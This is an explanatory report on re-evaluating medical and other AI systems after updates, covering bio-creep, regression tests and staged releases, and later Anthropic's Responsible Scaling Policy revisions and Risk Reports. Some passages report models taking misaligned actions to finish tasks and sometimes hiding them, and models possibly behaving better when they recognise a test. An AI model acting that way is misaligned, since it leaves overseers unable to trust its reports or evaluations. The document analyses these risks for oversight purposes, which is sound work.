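Few AI devices are authorised with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), although the counts disagree. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

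Dabek and colleagues called the low use a missed opportunity and suspected barriers that nobody has yet identified. They also found that about three quarters of the plans described how manufacturers would notify users of changes. Of these, 70% relied on labels or instructions for use, and only 30% on writing to users directly. A hospital that doesn't reread the label could therefore miss an update that the FDA approved and the manufacturer disclosed.

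One published example is an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original device for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The manufacturer also checked that the update did not perform meaningfully worse than the previous version in any subgroup.

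### How five acceptable updates can break the limit

Testing against two earlier versions is meant to prevent a problem that drug regulators call "bio-creep". Regulators sometimes approve a new drug based only on evidence that it is not much worse than an existing one. If the next drug is then held to the same standard against that new drug, a series of approvals can lead to a drug that nobody would have accepted at the start. Software is more exposed to this problem because a supplier can produce updates far faster than a company can produce drugs.

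Suppose the hospital accepts any update that adds no more than half a percentage point to the miss rate, and the supplier offers five that each add exactly that much:

| Version | Miss rate | Within half a point of the previous version? | Within half a point of the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 2.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 3.0% | Yes | No |
| Update 3 | 3.5% | Yes | No |
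| Update 4 | 4.0% | Yes | No |
| Update 5 | 4.5% | Yes | No |

If the hospital compares each update only with the previous version, it approves all five, because no single update looks serious. The model then misses about 281 urgent letters a year instead of 125, and breaks the 4% limit. If it compares each update with the original, it stops at 2.5%.

The stricter comparison can rule out useful updates. Update 2 might have saved staff an hour's reading a day by flagging fewer routine letters. At 3% it would still have met the hospital's limit, and some hospitals would gladly have accepted the trade.

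The hospital will also refuse some updates that do no harm, because it has to estimate the miss rates from a sample. Suppose it runs an update on its 600 old urgent letters and 12 outcomes change. It can show with 95% confidence that the update adds less than half a point to the miss rate only if at least eight of the 12 changes are improvements. If the update is exactly as good as the original, each change is equally likely to go either way, and eight or more will be improvements only about 19% of the time. The hospital would therefore refuse about four in five such updates. To give them an 80% chance of passing, it would need nearly 5,000 urgent letters, or about 200 working days' worth.

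### Testing the approval rules

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer repeatedly proposing updates to a diagnostic model. An update was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five percentage points lower than the reference model's and at least one was higher. They ran each simulation 50 times under six approval rules.

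In the first simulation, each update the manufacturer proposed lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the two measures swapped roles each time. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternately got worse and better. In the third, every proposed model was a large improvement on the approved one.

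| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, slowly worsening updates | Final sensitivity, updates that rise and fall | Average sensitivity over time, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
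| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| Compare with every approved version, but allow more errors after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last version let the model get worse. About nine updates passed, and the share of cases the model missed rose from 21% to 28.5%. Comparing only with the original prevented this but failed in the second simulation. Once the model had improved well beyond the original, an update much worse than the current version could still beat the original and pass. A hospital would have the same problem if its supplier had cut the miss rate from 2% to 1%, because an update that raised it back to 2% would look no worse than the version the hospital first approved.

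Feng and colleagues therefore proposed the last two rules in the table. The first requires a new version to pass against the original, then against each later approved version from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. The rule also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 consecutive rounds. If the manufacturer proposes an update every round and the rule divides this allowance evenly, each update has at most a 1.3% chance of a bad approval, instead of the usual 5%.

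The other rule requires the same comparisons but suits products whose users can tolerate an occasional setback. When the manufacturer proves that a version is better than the last benchmark, that version becomes the new benchmark and the manufacturer gets a larger allowance for errors.

The drawback of both rules was mostly delay. In the third simulation, average sensitivity under them was one to two points lower than under a rule that compared only with the last version. Feng and colleagues mention a gap of 4% between some of the final models, but their table shows almost none. In another simulation, where the manufacturer retrained on more and more data, average sensitivity was 92% if the rule approved everything, 84% if it compared with the last version, and 82.5% if it compared with every version. Most of the loss came from requiring proof at all, and the extra protection against bio-creep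 lowered sensitivity by only another 1.5 points.

The protection fails if patients change in ways that alter which model is best. In one simulation of this, comparing with every approved version led to a final sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the original model had been left in place, because updates that looked better on the previous month's data were worse in the current month. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. Feng and colleagues also concluded that their two rules could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that human experts might do a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

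The simulations show that bio-creep can happen, but not how often real manufacturers' updates cause it. Testing against both the original and the last version, as the FDA advises, would have caught the failures in the first two simulations. US law adds another safeguard. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If that older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any planned changes. But once the FDA clears the updated device in a new submission, later submissions can use that device as the comparison, so performance could still decline slowly from one submission to the next.

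The EU definition of substantial modification doesn't mention cumulative effects. A provider could argue that none of five small updates affected compliance, even if the system performs much worse after the fifth than when the provider first assessed it. The provider's monitoring should show that decline.

### Drift that nobody caused

If both sets of rules covered the hospital's model, they would treat its possible problems like this:

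| What happens | New EU assessment? | New FDA submission? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the model according to an approved plan | No | No |
| The supplier makes an unplanned change that lowers accuracy | Yes, if it affects compliance | Yes, if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| The supplier starts selling the model for diagnosis | Yes | Yes |
| More doctors write by hand | No | No |
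| A new guideline makes another symptom urgent | No | No |
| The nurse stops reading the unflagged letters | No | No |

In the last three rows, nobody has modified the product. But the new guideline in the earlier examples raised the miss rate from 2% to 18%, a much larger increase than most updates would cause.

Monitoring and incident reports are meant to catch such cases, but they catch sudden failures better than slow ones. *AEGIS*, a paper proposing a system for monitoring medical AI, notes that gradual decline is not a reportable event in the US, so the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it. If the hospital's model misses one urgent letter a day instead of one every two days, each miss still looks like the kind of error people expected when they approved the model.

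Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey expects patients and developers to benefit only if governments enforce and fund the monitoring. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after deployment. In 2023, Britain's medicines regulator agreed principles for change plans with its American and Canadian counterparts. EU guidance discusses a similar approach, according to *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union*.

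For now, fixing a model can require a new approval even when continuing to use it unfixed does not. If handwritten referrals push up the hospital's miss rate, nobody needs a new approval to keep using the model. But if the supplier retrains it to read handwriting better, it may need one, because retraining is a modification. A change plan can avoid this, because the FDA lets manufacturers name observed drift as a trigger for retraining. The supplier would have to foresee the problem, or at least describe it broadly enough, when it first applied for approval.

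## What is tested again, and does the system keep running meanwhile?

When a trigger reopens the hospital's decision, someone has to choose which tests to repeat and whether the model keeps sorting letters in the meantime. Many software teams seem to do little testing at this point. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications whose developers had replaced a retired language model. Only 4.5% of the messages recording the change mentioned an evaluation, and 11% of the changes added test code. Some developers may have tested without recording it, but most apparently just changed the model's name.

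### The order of a re-evaluation

Suppose the supplier is about to retire the hospital's pinned version and offers a successor. The hospital could work through six steps:

1. Establish what changed, by comparing the new configuration with each row of the authorisation.
2. List the evidence that depended on it. Besides the 600-letter test, this includes the test of the nurse, because a new model may miss letters that are harder for the nurse to spot.
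3. Repeat those tests, running the old version alongside the new one if it is still available.
4. Test for failures that the old version never had, such as following instructions hidden in a letter.
5. Decide whether to confirm, change or withdraw the authorisation.
6. Record the new baseline.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas did much of this after upgrading RayStation, software that outlines organs on CT scans so that radiotherapy planners can limit the dose to them. *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation model* (Barati, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The team reused the scans from the original approval, which came from 18 to 21 patients for each part of the body, and compared both versions' outlines with those that doctors had approved.

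Average agreement was stable or slightly better for most organs. But in one patient the new version drew the spinal canal along the chest wall, a failure that staff could find only by looking at individual cases. The centre confirmed the software for the head and neck, chest and male pelvis, and added the abdomen after testing the software on 20 new patients. It again refused to use the software for breast cancer, because the software had outlined one patient's shoulder as the breast. One co-author works for the supplier.

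The order of the tests can also save work. Verint, a customer-service software company, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), Verint first dropped candidates that couldn't produce the required format, which eliminated two OpenAI models before anyone graded their answers. It then compared the rest with the old model for correctness, refusals and speed, and checked their style last. Verint used about 150 human-graded answers to estimate how often its automatic graders were wrong.

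### When is a partial re-test enough?

A partial re-test repeats only the tests that the change could have affected. Tomita, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal for a Method for Assessing the Quality*, suggest an efficient way to re-test software like RayStation. They compared the old and new versions' outlines, then checked them against doctors' outlines only where the versions differed. The hospital's test on its old letters follows the same principle. This works if the old version's answers are still acceptable, but after a new guideline, both versions may give the same wrong answer for a letter.

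Deciding how much to re-test from the type of change alone is risky. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a programme that fully re-tested a model after changes to its architecture but considered a full re-test redundant after coding errors were corrected. That may be fine for a small correction, but Anthropic's faults in 2025 came from the software and servers around its models.

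The supplier's list of changes may also be a poor guide to what needs re-testing. RayStation's supplier had updated eight of the existing organ models, but not those for the jawbone or lungs. Yet Barati and colleagues found that the jawbone outlines had improved and the left lung outlines had become slightly worse. A re-test of only the eight updated models would have missed both changes.

Settings chosen for an old model can work badly with a better one. Lunit's software scores each chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis, and clinics choose the score above which they order further tests. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a new version detected the disease better but gave higher scores. *Beyond overall accuracy* found that keeping the old cut-off with the new version reduced the share of people without tuberculosis whom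 the software correctly cleared from 45.8% to 23.1%. A clinic would have needed to choose a new cut-off before using the update.

Partial re-testing is least reliable when a new general-purpose model changes many behaviours at once. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 tasks, 50 times each. They counted a task as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. In all nine comparisons, some tasks got reliably better and others got reliably worse. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following tasks rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of those tasks got reliably worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were often inconsistent, so such changes may be rarer in routine work.

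The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 when the marker ignored surface formatting. The hospital should therefore test the new model with the software that will read its flags. It should also use the same test software for both versions, because *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) found that changing the test software alone can change which tests a model passes.

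### Are 15 misses worse than 12?

The new version misses 15 of the hospital's 600 urgent letters, or 2.5%, compared with 12 for the old version. The upper bound on the new version's miss rate is about 3.8%, so it meets the 4% limit, but one more miss would have made it fail.

To find out whether the new version is worse than the old one, the hospital can compare them letter by letter:

| | New version catches the letter | New version misses it |
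|---|---|---|
| Old version catches the letter | 581 | 7 |
| Old version misses it | 4 | 8 |

McNemar's test uses only the 11 letters on which the versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each of these letters is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to four is:

2 × [C(11, 0) + C(11, 1) + C(11, 2) + C(11, 3) + C(11, 4)] ÷ 2<sup>11</sup> = 2 × 562 ÷ 2,048 = 55%

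A result this uneven would therefore be common even if nothing had got worse. A different number of disagreements between the two versions would not have made the result much clearer. The figure would be 25% if the new version had missed the same 12 letters and three more, and 70% if the two versions had missed entirely different letters.

The test depends on how evenly the disagreements split, so a large number of them isn't enough to show that one version is worse. *RAGFlip* (2026) used the test to compare two replacements for a search component. Among the queries that the old component had handled on one dataset, 226 failed only with the first replacement and 220 failed only with the second, so the test found no real difference. On another dataset, the split was 84 to 38, which would almost never happen by chance.

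The hospital's result doesn't show that its two versions are equally good either. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in miss rates runs from the new version being about 0.6 percentage points better to 1.6 points worse. Over a year, that is between 36 fewer missed letters and 99 more. If the new version is half a point worse and the versions keep disagreeing at this rate, the hospital would need about 5,700 urgent letters, or 230 working days' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

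This version passes the hospital's 4% limit but would have failed Verint's rule, which dropped any model whose interval included a decline in correctness. Either rule is defensible, but the hospital should choose one before it sees the results.

The hospital would probably learn more from reading the 11 letters than from the test. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 judged the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but reached the same verdict on only 11 of the 18 items. The hospital could run its 11 letters 50 times on each version, 1,100 requests in all, to see which differences persist.

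### Why the same 600 letters become less useful

Suppose five of the seven newly missed letters mention the urgent symptom only on the second page. Staff add an instruction to read every page, and the model then catches all five. It now misses ten of the 600 letters, but this figure is probably too low because staff wrote the instruction to fit those letters. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence, so the hospital should test the instruction on letters that nobody used in writing it.

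Trying many versions causes the same problem, as when a supplier tests five models and reports only the best. If staff try ten sets of instructions that all have a true miss rate of 4%, the chance that at least one passes by luck is up to about 28%. The letters could also end up in a later model's training data if the supplier trains on its customers' requests.

The hospital can limit the damage by reserving some letters for final decisions and adding new ones at each re-evaluation. If it replaces a quarter of the set each time, it needs 150 new urgent letters, which it receives in six working days. It should still keep the old letters to compare versions.

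A model that recognises a test may also behave differently during it than in ordinary use. It might recognise old letters as a test because they have last year's dates or blanked-out names, or arrive 600 at a time. If training had rewarded the model for being careful when a situation looked like a test, it could score better on those letters than on the daily post, and repeating the test wouldn't reveal the difference. The reporting framework in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes contamination, gaming and awareness among the matters to address before an evaluation. The hospital could mix test letters into the daily post in the usual format, then compare the model's miss rate on them with the miss rate that clinicians find in ordinary letters.

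### What runs in the meantime?

The hospital has six main options while it gathers evidence:

| Interim measure | At the hospital | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the old version | Staff switch back to the earlier model | The supplier still offers it, and the switch caused the problem |
| Parallel running | Both versions process every letter, but staff see only the old version's flags | The old version is still safe to use |
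| Release to a small share | The new version sorts 5% of letters | Any harm in that share is tolerable, and staff would notice it |
| Narrower use | People sort all letters about children | The problem affects a group that staff can identify |
| More human checking | Clinicians read every unflagged letter | They have time, and they catch what the model misses |
| Suspension | People sort all 500 letters a day | They do it better than the faulty model |

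When returning to an old version, *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration rather than only the model, because other parts may have changed too. Returning can also bring back old mistakes. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that reversing a successful upgrade can make more correct answers wrong than the upgrade did.

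Returning to the old version also doesn't help patients whose letters the new version has already missed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns that restoring a configuration doesn't reverse effects that have already occurred outside the system. The hospital should therefore run the old version on every letter still in the ordinary queue.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested keeping the new version of a model and sending only the riskiest 10% of requests to the old one. They used small open models. Among the examples they discuss, only one gave a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

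### Parallel running and staged release

In medicine, parallel running is often called a silent trial, because clinicians don't see the model's output. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 75 such evaluations in 16 countries. These trials can reveal missing data or results that arrive too late to use, but not how staff would respond to the output. Campanella and colleagues also caution that their trial software does not establish safety or clinical effectiveness. Penda Health, a primary-care provider, built a silent mode into its AI adviser. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that testing before deployment did not reveal that slow systems were delaying the advice. Penda discovered this only by watching clinicians use the live tool.

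Parallel running suits the hospital because clinicians can compare the two versions by reading only the letters on which their results differ. If there are 15 a day and each takes two minutes, this takes half an hour a day. After 24 working days, the versions would have processed another 600 urgent letters without putting any patient at extra risk. The hospital would still need to check a random sample to find letters that both versions miss.

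Airbnb, which runs a marketplace for holiday rentals, combined parallel running with a staged release when it replaced its customer-support assistant. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by Airbnb employees, describes the change. The company first ran real requests through both systems but sent customers only the old system's replies. It had set limits for launch, including at least 90% correct replies and at most 1% bad ones. People also reviewed 1,173 of the new system's conversations. One development version passed the correctness checks but failed an internal risk check, so Airbnb did not extend it to more users.

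At the 5% stage, in March 2026, Airbnb compared 1,346 users of the new system with 1,328 users of the old one. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The share of users who reached a human agent barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, which suggests that the assistant wasn't keeping people from help they needed. The share who solved their problem without an agent rose by about five points, with a confidence interval from a two-point fall to a 12-point rise. The stage was therefore large enough to measure a common behaviour but not to settle whether customers were better served. Airbnb then expanded by region and language, keeping the old system available. This was a planned replacement, so it doesn't show how well the method works in an emergency.

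A small release protects patients but produces evidence slowly. If the hospital's new version sorts 5% of letters, it receives about five urgent ones every four days. Even if clinicians check all of them, the monitoring chart would detect a problem as slowly as when they check only one letter in 20. Srivastava adds that a percentage limits only the scale of harm. An urgent letter in the 5% can still wait ten weeks unless a clinician reads the unflagged letters the same day.

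*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends deciding before the trial what will stop it and who may stop it. It also says the new version should not change during the trial, because staff would then be monitoring a different version from the one that passed the test. If the incoming letters are changing too, the hospital should compare both versions over the same days. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that even this comparison uses shifting data, so its result may not last.

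### When switching off does more harm

Suspending the model can carry risks, because patients then depend on whatever replaces it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that may be dangerous to stop while it is supporting a person.

Suppose the hospital's staff miss 12% of urgent letters, as staff at the second hospital do. If the model's miss rate has risen to 5%, it misses about 12 urgent letters in ten working days. Staff sorting by hand would miss 30 and spend about 17 hours a day on the work. Suspending the model would make things worse, even though it is over its limit. But after the new guideline in the earlier example, the model missed 18% of urgent letters, so handing the work to staff who knew the guideline would help.

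The hospital should measure how well people sort letters before it needs them to take over, because staff who haven't done it for a year may be slower and less accurate than they were. Restricting the model may be better than stopping it. If it fails mainly on letters about children, people can sort those 20 letters a day and leave the rest to the model.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends testing a system again, where warranted, before reactivating it after a change. It also advises investigating the cause before retraining, since the cause may be a scanner or a change in procedure.

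### The outcome and the record

The person who owns the risk can then confirm the authorisation, confirm it with conditions, narrow it or withdraw it. The decision can differ between uses of the same product, as it did at MD Anderson.

The hospital's new version meets the limit and the old one will soon be unavailable, so confirming with conditions seems reasonable. The owner might authorise the new version for 90 days and have clinicians read every unflagged letter longer than one page until a test on new letters shows that the added instruction works. If the old version were staying available and the new one offered no other benefit, the hospital would have little reason to switch.

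Like the original acceptance, the new record needs an owner, reasons and an expiry date. It should also give:

- the trigger, and the exact old and new configurations
- the evidence that the hospital kept, repeated or discarded, with reasons
- all the results, including failed versions and the letters on which the versions disagreed
- the interim measures, their dates and any patients affected
- the decision and any conditions
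- the way back to an earlier version, if there is one

Test settings need particular care because anyone who repeats a test without knowing the original settings might mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published AI results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

The hospital must also decide which baseline its monitoring chart will use. If the true miss rate is now 2.5% and the chart is still set to 2%, a threshold of 3 will raise a false alarm about once every 660 urgent letters instead of every 1,300. Moving the baseline to 2.5% avoids this, but the hospital should keep the original 2% in the record so that it can notice a slow decline over many updates.

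## How do developers of the most capable models revise their risk judgements?

The hospital can compare a new miss rate with the original 2% because it can count missed letters. Developers of the most capable AI models have to accept risks that nobody can measure this way, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging its developer's safety work. They judge these risks from tests of what the model can do, evidence about their safeguards, and a good deal of argument.

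Anthropic is the best-documented case. Since September 2023 it has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

### The old rule: a limit and a retest

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". The policy listed capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, but put no number on "acceptable". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use weapons such as biological ones. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

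Anthropic had to do a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's "effective compute" had grown at least fourfold on tests relevant to the risks. This measure converts better performance into the extra training computation that would have produced it.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of getting more out of a model had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it couldn't yet measure the effect of these improvements.

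Comparing each new model with the last fully assessed one kept small steps from adding up unnoticed, as they do in bio-creep. Suppose a developer fully assessed one model and then built three more, each with 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. Each step is well below the fourfold threshold, but the third new model has 4.9 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it would need a full assessment.

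Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. If the required ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, or replace the model with a less capable one. It also had to re-approve ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

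The rule had practical effects. Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against weapons misuse, and the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. But Anthropic also changed the rule. The first version required testing every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of revisions that it once finished three days late, and it then doubled the interval, arguing that short deadlines led to rushed tests. Awkwardly, version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, and it no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued, reasonably, that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model.

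### From "acceptable" to "justified"

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risk below an acceptable level whatever other companies did. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop well-resourced states from stealing a model is now an industry recommendation rather than part of Anthropic's own plans.

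Anthropic has replaced the old limit with Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It can therefore describe a risk as high and still go ahead. The hospital would be doing the same if it replaced its 4% limit with a statement that the model does more good than harm, partly because other hospitals will use worse models.

Anthropic gave three main reasons. The thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

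Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later thresholds alone. The third reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Such a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

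They still worried about losing the pause commitment. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not cause the same reaction. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. They thought a company so convinced that there is a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

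Williams and Freund ended up more positive about Anthropic's new policy than they began, mainly because they expected the Risk Reports and the published safety goals to make the company more transparent. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

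The collective action argument is a good reason to expect little from one developer pausing alone, but every competitor can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will have a limit. Anthropic responds with conditional promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will make an equally strong one or delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply.

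### What a Risk Report covers and who approves it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest revision, took effect on 8 July and requires a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover every publicly deployed model, plus any model used only inside the company that could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes internal models doing large-scale research with full autonomy.

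Anthropic must produce a separate analysis between reports if it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed, or if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish. The policy attaches no number to "significantly", so these triggers depend more on judgement than the old fourfold rule did and are easier to dispute than the calendar deadline.

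The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still accept the risk. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will find that argument tempting.

Anthropic must get an external review if the Trust requests one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research) and is so heavily redacted that an outsider couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly complete version of the report, and publishes its findings, though a review that the Trust requests may be private. Before the Trust gained this power, Williams and Freund called the conditions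 for compulsory review narrow and said that when they weren't met, Anthropic would be judging its own work.

### Five versions in five months

| Version | Main change | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Replaces the absolute limit with Risk Reports and non-binding safety goals | Removes the implied duty to pause; existing safeguards stay |
| 3.1, 2 April | Defines the research threshold as doubled progress in AI capabilities, not doubled productivity of researchers | Rules out a reading that models would probably have met sooner |
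| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Gives someone outside management the power to demand a review |
| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and adjusts the triggers for separate analyses | Changes how Anthropic will judge later models |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrows the research threshold again, adds the 30-day coverage rule, and requires Anthropic to disclose redactions | Lets a report omit the latest month; guarantees the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

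As Anthropic describes them, none of the four later revisions required the company to withdraw a model or add a safeguard. The change to external review is probably the most useful, because it doesn't depend on the chief executive's agreement.

The research threshold has changed the most. Version 2.2 had two levels, and the lower one was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level and its requirement for an affirmative case. Anthropic still published its analysis of Opus 4.6's sabotage risks, in a report it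 had already promised.

### Why two ratings rose in August

In February 2026, Anthropic described the overall risk from misaligned models as "very low but not negligible". In an April document, it still described the risk as "very low", but higher than before. It also reported that models had been willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, had actively hidden what they were doing.

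Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, raised the rating to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same rating. The rating depends on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from any that existed. An incident can weaken one claim without defeating the whole argument, which may be why the rating rose by only one step. Under version 3.4, that increase didn't by itself require Anthropic to restrict anything or respond in any other particular way.

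The second change concerned a safeguard, not the models' capabilities. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February Risk Report was therefore published while a safeguard it relied on was partly switched off. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

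The hospital would be in the same position if it found that nobody had been passing one clinic's unflagged letters to the nurse, a gap that no test of the model could have revealed. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one, and this kind of disclosure is a good argument for the requirement. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was sceptical of Risk Reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have kept quiet.

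The reports also go out of date quickly. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the coverage date, 15 July, was before Claude Opus 5 was released. The report did cover "Model 2", an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release.

### Was AI doubling the pace of AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed what the February report said about automated research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research was very low. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a survey of how staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating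 it.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was tolerable, although it in effect judged Anthropic's evidence to be poor. It agreed because its own tests and the model's record since release supported the same conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* took account of edits that Anthropic was expected to make and reached the same verdict.

By August the question had become harder. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also counts it as met if all of the following hold:

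- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. "Normal" means both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

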